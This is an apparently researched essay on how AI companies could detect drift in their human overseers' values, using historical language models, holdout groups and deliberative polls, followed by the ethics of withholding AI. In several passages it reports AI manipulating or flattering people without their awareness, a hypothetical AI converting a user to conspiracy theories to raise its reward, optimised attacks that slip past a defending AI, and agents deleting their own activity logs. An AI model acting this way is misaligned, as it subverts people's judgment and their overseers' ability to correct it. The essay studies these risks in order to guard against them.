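The models in the last row are the most relevant to overseers, although their makers wanted to test financial forecasts without training the model on later data. Differences between an overseer in 2026 and a model with a 2021 cutoff would reflect about five years of change, compared with almost a century for talkie.

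### How later text leaks in

Luo and colleagues tested several historical models for leakage, meaning information from after the cutoff. They collected 2,344 events from between 1700 and 2025 and measured how improbable each model found a description of the event:

surprisingness = −log₂(probability of the description) ÷ length in bytes

The historical models' scores began to rise around their cutoffs, while a modern model's scores stayed roughly flat. The team then asked the historical models about 1,744 of the events. Under the more lenient scoring, talkie's conversational version explained 53.3% of events from before its cutoff and 0.9% of later ones. The best figures for TypewriterLM were 20.5% and 0.3%. TimeCapsuleLLM, a smaller model, explained none of the later events, but this is weak evidence that it has no leakage because it explained only 0.5% of the earlier ones.

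Later text can get into the training data when documents are misdated. TypewriterLM could describe the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 because a much later volume of a journal founded before 1913 had passed the date filter. Some library records date every volume of a journal to the year the series began. Old books can also contain modern introductions and footnotes. Levine and colleagues found that modern software for transcribing scanned pages sometimes inserts modern facts, so they used older software. Even so, talkie could give some details of the Second World War and the United Nations.

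Instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to answer questions, can also introduce AI influence. Levine and colleagues began with examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers, trained talkie to produce answers that Claude preferred, and finished with conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this makes talkie's behaviour anachronistic, and an earlier version wrote in listicles after this tuning. This kind of tuning makes a model unsuitable as a reference for studying AI's influence, because the judge is one of the systems whose influence the reference is supposed to exclude.

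Luo and colleagues were stricter, allowing TypewriterLM's training answers to contain only words from a pre-1913 source passage and common function words such as "the". But a modern language model helped select the answers, and Claude wrote the first 1,000 instructions. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) used a small OpenAI model to discard tuning examples containing facts that could become outdated. A claim that it is kind to tell lonely people what they want to hear contains no such fact, so it would pass the filter.

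Luo and colleagues point out that leaked values are much harder to find than leaked facts. If a model with a 1913 cutoff describes a law from 1964, later text must have leaked into its training data. But a liberal answer about divorce could come from either later text or a liberal author writing in 1905.

A company could avoid instruction tuning by using the base model, which only continues text, and comparing the probabilities it gives to "acceptable" and "unacceptable" as the next word. Underwood and colleagues tested both probability scoring and generated answers on 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. Talkie's base model ranked first among open models when they were scored by the probability each gave to authentic answers. When models generated their own answers in the style and perspective of a given period, talkie's conversational version scored 32.9 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6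 scored 71.7, on a scale where authentic passages average 90. GPT-5.6's answers were more convincing, but it can't serve as an unexposed baseline because it was trained on text written after 1930. The team concluded that no model yet provides a firm foundation for research based on probabilities.

### What talkie's moral answers looked like

In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) put 12 moral questions to talkie and GPT-5.5. They adapted the questions from old Gallup polls and the General Social Survey, on subjects including contraception, the death penalty and interracial marriage. They turned each question into an unfinished sentence, had each model complete it 25 times, and generally counted the model's most frequent verdict as its answer. The two models gave opposite answers to ten of the 12 questions. The researchers had chosen contested subjects,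 so the models would not necessarily disagree on most moral questions.

Eight of the questions came from Gallup, and on five of them talkie's verdict matched the direction of public opinion in the oldest available poll. Tossing a coin would do at least that well 36% of the time. The polls also date from after talkie's cutoff, some by decades, so opinion might have changed in between. The comparison therefore provides little evidence that talkie's answers reflect what most people thought in 1930.

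### Can a model answer for people?

*Large Language Models based on historical text could offer informative tools* (Varnum, Baumard and colleagues, 2024) proposes using historical models as simulated participants in psychology experiments. Popular Science's *This AI thinks it’s the 1800s* quotes the team's suggestion that the responses of these "faux individuals" could in principle reflect the psychology of past societies. Varnum told Scientific American that researchers might correct for bias in who wrote the surviving texts by fine-tuning the models or weighting their responses, but he called the problem tricky.

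*What Do Historical Language Models Model?* argues that these models represent the structure of surviving archives rather than past minds or populations. It distinguishes claims about texts, public discourse and populations, each of which needs more evidence than the one before. A model with a 2021 cutoff might support a claim about how people wrote about privacy that year, but a company that used it in place of a holdout group would be making a claim about what a population thought, which needs more evidence.

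Research on simulated survey respondents gives some support for using models as stand-ins in limited ways. *Position: LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) reviewed comparisons between language models and human subjects and concluded that simulations are already good enough for pilot and exploratory studies. Saha and colleagues found that models could often predict a country's answers at one point in time. But the models underestimated large changes in opinion, and a study of value drift has to measure change.

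Simulated respondents can also make results look too precise. A company could draw 10,000 answers from a model and calculate a tiny standard error, but if the model's average is 6 points away from that of the people it represents, drawing more answers will not reduce that difference. Underwood and colleagues add that compressing documents into a model may smooth out the differences between them, so simulated opinions may be less varied than real ones.

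### Asking a 1930 model about AI companions

Suppose a company wants to know how unexposed people would judge someone who confides in an AI companion every evening. The term "AI companion" does not appear in talkie's training text, apart from any leaks, so the company has to describe one. Following Yakura's method, it might give talkie the unfinished sentence "Confiding every evening in a machine that replies as a friend would is" and have it complete the sentence with a verdict, then a reason.

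The reason talkie gives for its verdict helps show how it interpreted the sentence. Yakura's team found that talkie treated an early version of their abortion question, about a woman ending a pregnancy, as a question about childbirth. Similarly, a reader in 1930 would have taken "talking machine" to mean a gramophone. If talkie replied that the habit was foolish because a machine only repeats what someone has recorded, its verdict would not apply to an AI companion.

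A longer description would prevent this mistake but could influence the answer. The company could truthfully describe the chatbot as a machine that never tires of listening and never mocks anyone, or as one whose owner stores every word and profits from longer conversations. If talkie's answer were favorable to the first and unfavorable to the second, that would show that the answer depends on the description. The company could instead ask about a familiar analogue, such as the paid companions whom wealthy women employed in 1930, but then someone in 2026 would have to decide how closely a chatbot resembles a paid companion.

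Even a consistent answer would be hard to interpret. It would extend what people wrote before 1931 about machines, loneliness and friendship to something they had never seen, and no poll from the time could confirm it. Lehr (2024) found that a chatbot had little success predicting highly novel data, which is a reason to be cautious. The answer also wouldn't represent someone in 2026 who has never used AI, because that person has lived with television, the internet and friends who use chatbots.

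A model with a 2021 cutoff would need less explained to it, because its training text would cover voice assistants and early companion apps such as Replika. But the people who wrote about those apps had already had some contact with AI. An earlier cutoff reduces this exposure but also makes the model less relevant as a reference.

### Total change and the part AI caused

Comparing overseers with a frozen reference has the same weakness as comparing them with their own past, because any difference reflects everything that happened in between, including elections, wars and new laws. In the worked example, a record of the overseers' first ratings shows their 8-point rise, but only the holdout suggests that 3 of those points would have happened without AI.

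Extending a trend from before 2022 can give a wrong estimate of the natural shift, because trends can reverse, as American support for same-sex marriage did. A straight line through Gallup's figures for 1996 and 2022 predicts support of almost 78% in 2026, which is 13 points too high. A company that used this line as its baseline would attribute the whole gap to AI, though party politics is a more obvious explanation.

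Yakura and colleagues imagine training two copies of a model whose data ends in 1930 on different versions of the next 20 years, one of which leaves out the Second World War. A company could similarly take a model with a 2021 cutoff and train one copy on all later text and another on later text without AI's influence. But removing AI-written pages would not be enough, because the people who wrote the rest also use AI. Yakura's team acknowledges that nobody could check the imaginary history against a real record.

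### Using a frozen reference with a living holdout

A frozen reference can reveal changes that a holdout misses. Suppose the company finds that comparable people answered its question in 2021, before either group's first rating, and gave an average of 46 (an invented figure, like the others in the example).

| | 2021 archive | First rating | Later rating | Change since 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
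| Exposed overseers | 46 | 50 | 58 | +12 |
| Holdout | 46 | 50 | 53 | +7 |

The difference between the groups is 5 points, as before. The archive shows that the holdout has also moved 7 points since 2021, but it doesn't show why. If second-hand influence pushed both groups the same way, and society would not have moved the other way without AI, the full effect of AI on the overseers since 2021 is between 5 and 12 points. The lower limit comes from comparing the overseers with the holdout, and the upper limit from comparing them with the archive. These limits don't account for sampling error or for differences between the people in the archive and those in the study.

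The company could also use the archive to notice if both groups drift together. If the overseers and the holdout both reached 65, the gap between them would be zero, but both would be 19 points from the 2021 figure. The company would then have a reason to look for second-hand influence.

If the company uses a historical model as part of its reference, it should keep both groups from talking to the model, because a model trained on old text can still change people's opinions. In the experiment by Yakura and colleagues, people rated on a seven-point scale how much their predecessors of a century ago valued being kind and honest. The average rating fell by 0.83 points among people who interacted with talkie, a historical model, and by 0.15 among those who interacted with GPT-5.5.

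Companies can also create new references for later use by surveying never-users in 2026. Their answers will already reflect some second-hand influence from AI, so they cannot replace answers from 2021. But they can cover questions about AI agents and companions that earlier surveys left out, and by 2031 it will be too late to collect these answers.

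## Does a gap between the groups show that the exposed overseers were corrupted?

A gap between the groups shows only that the exposed overseers' values changed differently from the holdout's, not that AI corrupted them. Manipulation by AI could produce such a gap, but so could moral learning, the money and convenience that AI brings, or changes that isolation caused in the holdout.

Suppose the practice in the worked example is confiding in a chatbot every evening. Both groups initially rated it 50, but the exposed overseers now rate it 58 and the holdout rates it 53. The company has ruled out chance, uneven dropout and ignorance of how chatbots work, so it accepts that the 5-point gap is real and now has to find out what caused it.

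### Manipulation or moral learning

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as influencing someone without their full awareness or understanding in order to achieve a goal. Rational persuasion uses honest and rational arguments, so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. Researchers disagree about how to tell the two apart in practice. One overseer may have raised their ratings after learning from a chatbot that some lonely people have nobody else to talk to, checking the claim, and changing their mind. Another may have raised theirs by the same amount because a chatbot kept flattering them.

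Some definitions of manipulation also require intent. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reserves the word for influence that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy. But a chatbot may flatter people only because raters preferred flattering answers during training. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) raises the question of how to evaluate influence that no identifiable human intention explains. A company checking its overseers doesn't need to answer that question, because a view that rests on flattery is unreliable whether or not anyone intended the flattery.

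Asking overseers whether an AI manipulated them, or how satisfied they were with it, would reveal little. Participants in Teng and colleagues' experiment did not realise that a chatbot was trying to persuade them, and they rated it no more convincing than the one that made small talk. People who used biased autocomplete software were also unaware that their opinions had shifted, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites a finding that, compared with conversations with an ordinary helpful assistant, users preferred those that could lead them towards false beliefs or towards acting against their own values.

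A better test is whether the overseers' reasons hold up under criticism. The company could ask them to explain their ratings, have independent people check their factual claims, and then show them the best objections human critics can write. If their average rating then fell from 58 to 54, the AI probably gave them a one-sided case. If it stayed at 58, they may have learned something, or they may just be defending a view they had already stated.

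Showing the same reasons and objections to holdout members would help separate these possibilities. If their average rose to 57, that would show the reasons can persuade people whom no chatbot has flattered. The company should do this only at the end of the study, because the overseers' reasons may repeat an AI's arguments and so expose the holdout to them. The test can fail if an argument is wrong but so persuasive that neither group finds the flaw.

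### Does the shift follow the model's leanings?

If AI caused the shift, overseers should usually have moved towards the model's views. In the simulations from *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), the long-run average opinion always moved in the direction of the AI's bias, and moved further when users were less stubborn.

A model's views are hard to determine. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that leading systems take identifiable political positions on average, but that their answers to political questionnaires depend more on the prompt than on the model. The company should therefore measure the leanings in the answers its overseers received, instead of giving the model a questionnaire.

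A match between the model's leanings and the overseers' shift is evidence that the model caused the shift, but not that it manipulated anyone. Students also move towards the views of a good teacher. It would be more worrying if overseers moved towards the model's position on subjects on which it had never given them an argument.

The company could also randomly assign overseers to different models. If one model's users became more accepting of the practice and another's became less so, the two groups could not both be converging on the right answer. If both groups moved the same way, the models might share a good argument or a bias. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* notes that most larger models lean slightly to the left, so comparing them with one another could miss that bias. With 200 overseers using each of two models, and the variance assumed earlier, the company could reliably detect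 a difference of about 4.3 points between the groups.

### Money and convenience

Overseers may approve of AI because they benefit from it. AI companies pay them, some may own shares, and having a chatbot to talk to every evening is convenient.

Lotteries are good evidence of how money affects people's views because chance determines who wins. *Pocketbook Politics* (Brännlund et al.) compared Swedish winners of large prizes with similar people who had not won. The winners became more hostile to taxes on wealth, real estate and inheritances, but the study found no evidence that their moral values had changed. Other research has found that lottery winners become less egalitarian, so money may sometimes affect broader values.

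These results are a reason to check whether the gap is largest where overseers have something to gain. If the gap were 10 points for tools that the overseers use and zero for tools that only other people use, self-interest would be a plausible explanation, though the overseers may also have heard more arguments about their own tools. The company can remove most of the financial difference between the groups in advance by giving the holdout group the same pay and shares.

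Convenience is harder to equalise between the groups because it comes with using the tool. It is also not always a corrupting influence. Someone who finds that talking to a chatbot helps them sleep has learned a relevant fact about the practice, but may also have become less willing to think about its drawbacks.

### Changes caused by isolation

The overseers may have changed normally while isolation altered the holdout, as Dai's argument about isolation and moral development implies. Astronauts' values seem to change in isolation. *Value dynamics and interpersonal tension among astronauts during International Space Station missions* (Sandal and Smith, 2026) followed 12 men who spent 168 to 215 days in orbit. They filled in a values questionnaire before the mission, about every 30 days during it, and shortly after their return. Benevolence, or concern for the people around them, became less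 important and then recovered. Pleasure and power became more important and then declined. After the mission, only power remained noticeably more important than before.

The study had no control group, and the lowest scores for benevolence coincided with the arrival of new crew members and a change of commander, so isolation may not have been the cause. Living in a space station is also much harder than living without chatbots. Experiments in which people gave up Facebook are a closer comparison. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* found that deactivating either platform had almost no effect on political polarization. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, which reports on a French experiment, also found essentially none. These results are reassuring, although they concern political attitudes over fairly short periods rather than moral judgments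 over years.

The astronauts' changes were temporary, which is a reason to survey a holdout more than twice. A company that surveyed the astronauts only before the mission and halfway through would have concluded that they were becoming steadily more selfish.

To measure the effect of making a sacrifice, the company could ask a third group to keep using AI but give up something else that is about as inconvenient to lose, such as social media. Suppose this group's ratings rose by 6 points, compared with 8 for ordinary overseers and 3 for the holdout. If the effects simply add together, making a sacrifice accounts for 2 points of the 5-point gap and using AI accounts for the other 3.

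### How far a message pulls someone from idealized deliberation

In an exchange with Dai about automated message filters, Christiano suggested that a filter could recognise manipulation by judging how far a message pulls a person away from the conclusion they would reach through idealized deliberation. Idealized deliberation means thinking under the best conditions, such as with ample time and accurate information.

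He began with a simple case in which an AI is supposed to act on X, the judgment a person would reach by idealized deliberation. Nobody can carry out that process, so the AI observes X′, the judgment the person actually reaches, and uses it to form X″, its best guess at X. An attacker sends the person a message, M, that will distort X′, hoping to distort X″ as well.

The attack fails if the AI has all the attacker's information. Suppose both can predict that M will raise the person's rating by 5 points for reasons that idealized deliberation would reject. If the person reads M and answers 58, the AI can infer that they would otherwise have answered 53. More generally, the attacker cannot predictably push X″ in any direction, because the AI will already have allowed for that push. The AI should also rely less on X′ if it knows that M has distorted it.

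Christiano acknowledged that reality is more complicated. Nobody has defined idealized deliberation, and it probably involves other people. Those people's opinions are also evidence about X, and an attacker may know more about them than the defending AI does.

Dai worried about an attack that looks like an ordinary conversation about philosophy but that an AI has optimized to lead to a particular conclusion. The attack might depend on a false philosophical claim that neither the person nor their AI can recognise as false. Dai thought they could not be sure of recognising such a claim until someone had worked out which kinds of philosophical reasoning reliably lead to the truth.

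Christiano described a possible attack of this kind, in which the attacker generates several replies that a person might naturally give and sends the one that best supports its conclusion. Each reply looks normal, but the bias builds up over many exchanges. A defending AI would notice that the replies keep favouring one conclusion, but honest replies would do the same if that conclusion were right. The defender has not seen the replies the attacker rejected, so it may be unable to tell manipulation from rational persuasion.

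Christiano thought this problem would arise only when the answer depends on something other people know and the defender does not. Otherwise, the defender could judge the replies on their content. That seems right for factual claims, but it does not address Dai's worry about philosophical errors that nobody knows how to detect.

A holdout group gives the defender some of the missing information by showing where people's views go when no AI chooses what they hear. But the group's rating of 53 is not necessarily X, because after idealized deliberation people might endorse some of what the overseers learned from AI.

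### Comparing AI's influence with human deliberation

People can carry out a more modest kind of deliberation. In a deliberative poll, a method developed at Stanford in the 1980s, organisers survey a random, representative sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The participants discuss the issues in small groups and question experts who disagree with one another. The organisers then survey them again to see how their opinions have changed.

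*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used four American polls from 2019 to 2023 as a standard for judging AI's influence. The polls covered 65 proposals on 12 topics. Six topics were about how chatbots should behave, and the others were about voting, climate and energy, taxes, and benefits.

The team recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned each of them one topic and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model, for about 10 minutes on average. The rest, who served as controls, talked with it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals on their topic before and after the conversation.

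Average opinions tended to move in the same direction as they had in the polls. The association was significant for the general political proposals (P = 0.02) and for the proposals about chatbots (P = 0.01). The controls showed no significant association (P = 0.46 and 0.26), but there were only a third as many of them, so their averages were noisier. Also, a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other do not prove that the groups differ.

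The six models' effects did not differ significantly overall. Participants nevertheless rated GPT-5 lower than the others on most measures of quality, which is another sign that people's opinion of a model is a poor guide to its influence on them. All six models now have successors, and Hewitt and colleagues describe their results as a snapshot.

AI did not reproduce every effect of deliberation. In the polls, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale, but it hardly changed after the AI conversations. Opinions also became more spread out after the conversations, although the increase was not significantly larger than among the controls (P = 0.07). The team suggests that flattery might explain why AI did not bring opinions closer together, but did not test this.

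Using deliberative polls as a standard assumes that they improve people's opinions. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to choose what goes into the briefing materials, and that the method comes from a Western liberal tradition that not everyone shares. Polls also go out of date, so the team left out immigration and other subjects where the relevant information had changed. Even when AI moves opinions in the same direction as a poll, it may do so in a different way.

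AI might also influence people for the better in ways that a poll would not. Hewitt and colleagues therefore recommend investigating large differences one by one instead of automatically penalising the model. They consider some differences especially worrying, such as those that benefit the model's developer. A growing acceptance of confiding in chatbots would be one such difference if the overseers' employer sells a chatbot.

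A company could adapt this method by having a random half of its holdout deliberate about the practice with human moderators and experts. If that half's average rose from 53 to 57, people could move most of the way to the overseers' new view without AI. If it stayed at 53, the company would have more reason to suspect the AI's influence. A holdout of 400 would be slightly too small to reliably detect a 4-point difference between its halves.

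### Every baseline has faults

Whether the exposed overseers count as corrupted also depends on whose preferences are used to judge them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examined this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, for AI systems that can change the preferences of the people they serve. In their mathematical model, a reward function scores the AI's actions according to a person's preferences. The function depends on the person's state of mind, so the same action can score differently under their present and future preferences.

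In their main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, which would make him a conspiracy theorist. Bob currently scores this action at −100, but once converted he would score it at +100 each time the AI repeated it. An AI that plans at least three steps ahead and maximises Bob's total score will convert him, because the later gains outweigh the initial loss.

Most people would call that manipulation. But the numbers could be the same if the AI were persuading a reluctant patient to start a treatment they would later be glad of. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story in this way can make the influence seem desirable. Neither the mathematical structure nor the ratings of 53 and 58 show which self is right.

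The team compared eight ways to choose the preferences by which to judge an AI, and found faults in all of them.

| Preferences that count | Main fault |
|---|---|
| The person's preferences at each moment | Rewards the AI for changing what people want |
| Final preferences | Gives the AI free rein to influence people |
| Initial preferences | Can lock in views that people would have outgrown |
| Preferences after the natural shift | Gives up on improvement beyond the natural course |
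| Preferences at each moment, with all influence forbidden | May leave the AI little it can do |
| Preferences about the next step only | Can reward influence that does harm later |
| One set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to decide which set is correct |
| All the preferences the person could come to have | May permit only inaction |

In the worked example, the overseers' initial preferences give a standard of 50, the natural shift gives 53, and their final preferences give 58. A company that always returned to the holdout's 53 would be choosing the natural shift and rejecting any moral progress the overseers had made with AI's help.

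The last row of the table is the most cautious option. An AI may act only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as the AI doing nothing. This rules out showing Bob conspiracy theories, but it would also rule out the helpful treatment if the patient's present self objected.

### What a gap should trigger

The company should investigate a gap rather than automatically return to the holdout's values. It could start by checking whether isolation or self-interest explains the gap, since it can check this without deciding which group is right. It could then examine the overseers' reasons, compare models, and organise the human deliberation. Meanwhile, it should store the overseers' recent ratings separately so that it can retrain its systems without those ratings if necessary.

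Automatically deferring to the holdout group could lock in its mistakes. Dai made a similar point about people who ask AI systems to protect them from value drift but cannot distinguish drift from philosophical progress.

There is still a good case for sometimes deferring to the holdout. The people who investigate the gap will probably use AI themselves, so an argument that misled the overseers could mislead them too. If they cannot find a flaw in the overseers' reasons but the human deliberation does not support the new view, it may be safer to act on the holdout's judgment for now.

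Deference also makes sense when a mistake would be hard to undo. Let p be the probability that the overseers' new view is wrong, L the loss from acting on it if it is wrong, and D the loss from holding back if it is right. If one of the two groups is right, the company should hold back when

p × L > (1 − p) × D

Suppose the overseers have come to accept AI agents deleting their own activity logs. If wrongly allowing this would do ten times as much harm as wrongly forbidding it, the company should forbid it whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9%. If the two mistakes were equally harmful, p would have to be above 50%.

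This calculation favours whichever group is more cautious. If the overseers had become stricter than the holdout after watching agents fail, it would favour the overseers. For decisions that are hard to reverse, the company could therefore require both groups to approve, which is a practical version of the most cautious option that Carroll and colleagues considered. The requirement should have an end date, because otherwise a company that disliked its overseers' new views could block them indefinitely by never finishing its investigation.

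## Is it ethical to withhold AI from a control group?

Withholding AI from a control group can be ethical if its members are adults who freely agree, receive fair pay, can leave at any time, and keep their access to medical care that uses AI. Each condition weakens the study by making the holdout smaller, shorter or less isolated.

### What holdout members could lose

Holdout members may lose income, because many jobs now require AI and they might have to turn down work or a promotion. They would also miss years of practice with tools their colleagues use every day. Outside work, a student would lose an AI tutor, a patient might miss an AI check of a scan, and a blind person might lose software that describes photographs.

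Withholding AI could make people more or less lonely. People in the trial that paid ChatGPT users to stop using it became less lonely, but they stopped for only two weeks. Someone who relies on AI translation to talk with a neighbour might become lonelier without it.

Going without AI is probably a greater disadvantage when more people use it. *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* reports an experiment with 186 people in which parents would pay an average of $17.98 for a three-month AI subscription if 20% of their peers used AI, and $26.02 if 80% did. These amounts measure demand rather than harm from going without AI, and some parents may just fear being left behind.

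AI is also improving, which makes it hard to set fair compensation in advance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the average price of a month without AI at $124.50, or about $4,500 over three years. If that price rose by 50% a year, the total would be about $7,100, and a $4,500 payment fixed at the start would cover less than two thirds of it.

### Reasons to allow a holdout

AI may harm the people who use it, in which case the holdout group is better off. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) describes a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which 981 people used ChatGPT for 28 days. Those who spent more time with it were lonelier and socialized less at the end. The researchers randomized the kind of chatbot and the topics of conversation, but not the time people spent using it, so lonely people may have used it more.

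Society would also benefit, because a few hundred people giving up AI could reveal a drift in overseers' values that would otherwise pass into systems that millions use.

People already accept restrictions in other roles. Submarine crews spend months with little contact with home, and professional athletes give up many ordinary medicines. Jurors are the closest comparison, because judges tell them not to read about their case to protect their independent judgment. But holdout members would have to avoid a technology that affects most of daily life, possibly for years, rather than one subject for the length of a trial.

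### Equipoise

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they give some patients a treatment that may be worse. The usual requirement is equipoise, which means genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better. Freedman (1987) distinguished two versions of it in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*.

Theoretical equipoise exists when the evidence for two treatments is exactly balanced. Freedman rejected this standard because one early result, or even a doctor's hunch, would upset the balance and make the trial unethical. Clinical equipoise exists when the expert community has not agreed which treatment is better. A doctor can then prefer one treatment and still run the trial, as long as they recognise that competent colleagues prefer the other. Freedman added that the trial must be designed so that a successful result would settle the disagreement.

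Experts seem to disagree about what AI does to people's values. The persuasion experiments suggest that it could distort an overseer's judgment, but *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* reports that language models can give high-quality ethical advice, so using them could also improve that judgment.

The requirement that a trial be able to settle the disagreement is harder to meet. A study with only 20 people in each group could miss even a large drift, so finding no drift would persuade nobody. Asking 20 people to live without AI for years would then burden them and reveal very little. A study would also reveal little if second-hand influence had almost erased the difference between the groups. A laboratory that cannot join a larger study should choose a less demanding design, such as staggered access.

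### When the practical benefits are clear

Suppose experts disagree about AI's effect on values but agree that it saves time and money. In *Policy Equipoise and Interventional Superiority*, MacKay asks whether one policy counts as superior if researchers expect it to do better on one outcome but are uncertain about others. The answer matters for a holdout because its members lose the savings, while an overseer's drift mainly affects the people who use the systems that the overseer trains. Uncertainty about AI's effect on values therefore cannot by itself justify making holdout members worse off.

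Equipoise also comes from a doctor's duty to offer each patient the best treatment, and an AI company is not its overseers' doctor. Policy researchers have adapted the idea. *The Ethics of Public Policy RCTs* introduced policy equipoise, which requires that experts at least reasonably disagree about whether each group's policy is better than the best proven policy that is attainable and sustainable. Picchio argues in *What role should equipoise play in experimental development economics* that this version avoids the difficulties of applying the clinical one outside medicine. 3ie, which supports evaluations of development programmes, explains that when informed people disagree in this way, no participant is expected in advance to be worse off.

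An unpaid holdout would fail that test if everyone agreed that AI was useful, but payment can make up the difference. If someone considers a month without AI plus $300 as good as a month with AI, then paying them $300 a month means that joining the holdout does not leave them worse off by their own standards. But money can't make up for some losses, such as a missed cancer.

Some ethicists have argued for openly asking people to accept a loss. Freedman discusses a proposal by the statistician Paul Meier, who thought most people would give up a modest benefit so that researchers could learn something valuable. Freedman objected that a doctor should not offer a patient inferior treatment, and doubted that enough patients would agree to it. The objection about doctors has little force outside medical care, and paying participants partly addresses the doubt about recruitment.

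Scarcity is a weaker justification. *Public Policy Experiments Without Equipoise* (MacKay and Cohn, 2023) examines whether researchers may randomize access to something they expect to be better, for example because there is not enough for everyone. 3ie considers a lottery fair when the people in it have equally strong claims to a scarce good, and stronger claims than everyone else. But chatbots are cheap and plentiful, so any shortage would come from the holdout itself. The argument could apply to an expensive new tool if a company had only 50 licences.

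The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, last revised in October 2024, has stricter rules for medical research. Researchers must normally compare a new treatment with the best proven one. They may give a control group something less only if no proven treatment exists, or if there are compelling scientific reasons and the participants face no additional risk of serious or irreversible harm. The rule is a useful guide for a study of overseers' values, even though that is not medical research. There is a good scientific reason to use a holdout, because no other design can measure AI's total effect. Losing a convenient assistant is not a serious harm, but withholding AI could do serious harm if it led to a lost career or a late diagnosis.

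### Work, private life and medical care

How much a company has to withhold depends on what it wants to measure.

| AI withheld from | Likely losses | What the comparison can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Work only | Speed, experience, perhaps promotion | The effect of AI assistance on the job |
| Work and private life | Also convenience, help with learning, some social contact | The effect of all direct use |
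| Work, private life and medical care | Also, possibly, health | Almost nothing more |

A company that wants to know whether its AI assistant changes raters' values only needs to withhold AI from a control group at work. It can relieve most of the burden on those raters by giving them lower quotas and the same pay. To find out how far AI as a whole has shifted overseers' values, the company needs a control group that avoids AI at home too, which is a much greater burden.

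Neither purpose requires withholding medical AI. Software that marks a possible tumour for a radiologist does not expose the patient to moral arguments. Suppose a health exemption raised c, the fraction of AI's effect that reaches the holdout, from 0.25 to 0.27. The company would need about 422 people per group instead of 400 to detect the same true effect, and protecting participants' health is worth that small increase.

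Therapy chatbots are a harder case because conversations about someone's life and relationships are the kind that might change their values. The company could pay for a human therapist instead. If a participant's doctor still recommended the chatbot, the participant should be free to use it, and the researchers could record the exposure.

### Agreeing to something unfamiliar

People cannot easily give informed consent to a life without AI if they have never used it. Letting them try a chatbot for a month would show them what they would be giving up, but then they would no longer be unexposed. Human-written descriptions and conversations with former holdout members would help, though probably less than direct experience.

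Former AI users know what they are giving up today, but nobody knows what AI will be able to do in five years. The company should therefore ask for consent again every year, after telling members about important new uses in medicine, education and work. These updates may tempt some members to leave, but that would be better than keeping members ignorant so that they stay.

Employees may also find it hard to refuse their employer, so an outside organisation should recruit them and not tell their managers who declined.

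### The right to leave

The Declaration of Helsinki gives research participants the right to withdraw at any time without reprisal. This right conflicts with a comparison that needs the same people for years. Even short studies lose many participants. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited for a 28-day trial by OpenAI and MIT finished it, even though participants were offered $100 for completing it and had to use a chatbot rather than give one up.

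A company can reduce the damage by letting members who start using AI keep answering the moral questions for a smaller fee. The study would then lose only those who stopped answering.

The payment schedule also affects how free people are to leave. A company that promised $18,000 at the end of three years would make leaving in the last few months very expensive. Paying $450 a month and $1,800 at the end would cost the same if everyone stayed, and anyone who left early would keep what they had earned.

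Large payments can put pressure on poorer people to join. $500 a month is 20% of a $30,000 salary but only 3% of a $200,000 one, so a sum that interests a radiologist could be hard for a cleaner to refuse. Paying very little is also unfair, because participants would bear the cost of research that benefits the company. A moderate flat fee, with separate compensation for proven losses such as a missed contract, would avoid both problems better than one large sum. A waiting period between the offer and the decision would also help.

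### Holdouts that users never agreed to

Platforms such as Facebook have avoided these problems by testing users without asking for consent. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that social media users rarely hear about such tests, let alone consent to them. It considers the risk usually minimal, but recommends more caution on sensitive subjects, with either consent beforehand or an explanation afterwards.

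OpenAI has taken a stricter position on experiments concerning emotional well-being. Phang and colleagues write that ChatGPT's users should be told about such experiments and opt in, particularly when researchers are looking for harm. A review board approved their trial, in which participants gave explicit consent and used separate accounts. The trial is a precedent for asking permission, but not for withholding AI, because every group had a chatbot.

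The stricter position is right for overseers, because a person's moral values are at least as private as their mood. If a company secretly turned off AI suggestions for some of its raters and measured only their speed, this would be ordinary product testing. But it should ask the raters before tracking their views on honesty or privacy.

### Do people object to experiments as such?

Even a well-designed holdout may draw criticism that giving AI to everyone would not. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants, in which people often objected to an experiment comparing two policies even when they found each policy acceptable. In one study, people read about a hospital director who wanted doctors to follow a safety checklist. On a five-point scale of appropriateness, printing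 the checklist on every doctor's badge scored 3.93 and putting it on posters scored 4.35, but an experiment that randomly assigned patients to one or the other scored 2.74.

Consent was part of the explanation. In the four experiments where the researchers analysed written comments, 18% of those who judged an experiment complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected. Fewer than 1% of those who judged the same policy applied to everyone made this complaint, although nobody had asked the people affected in that case either.

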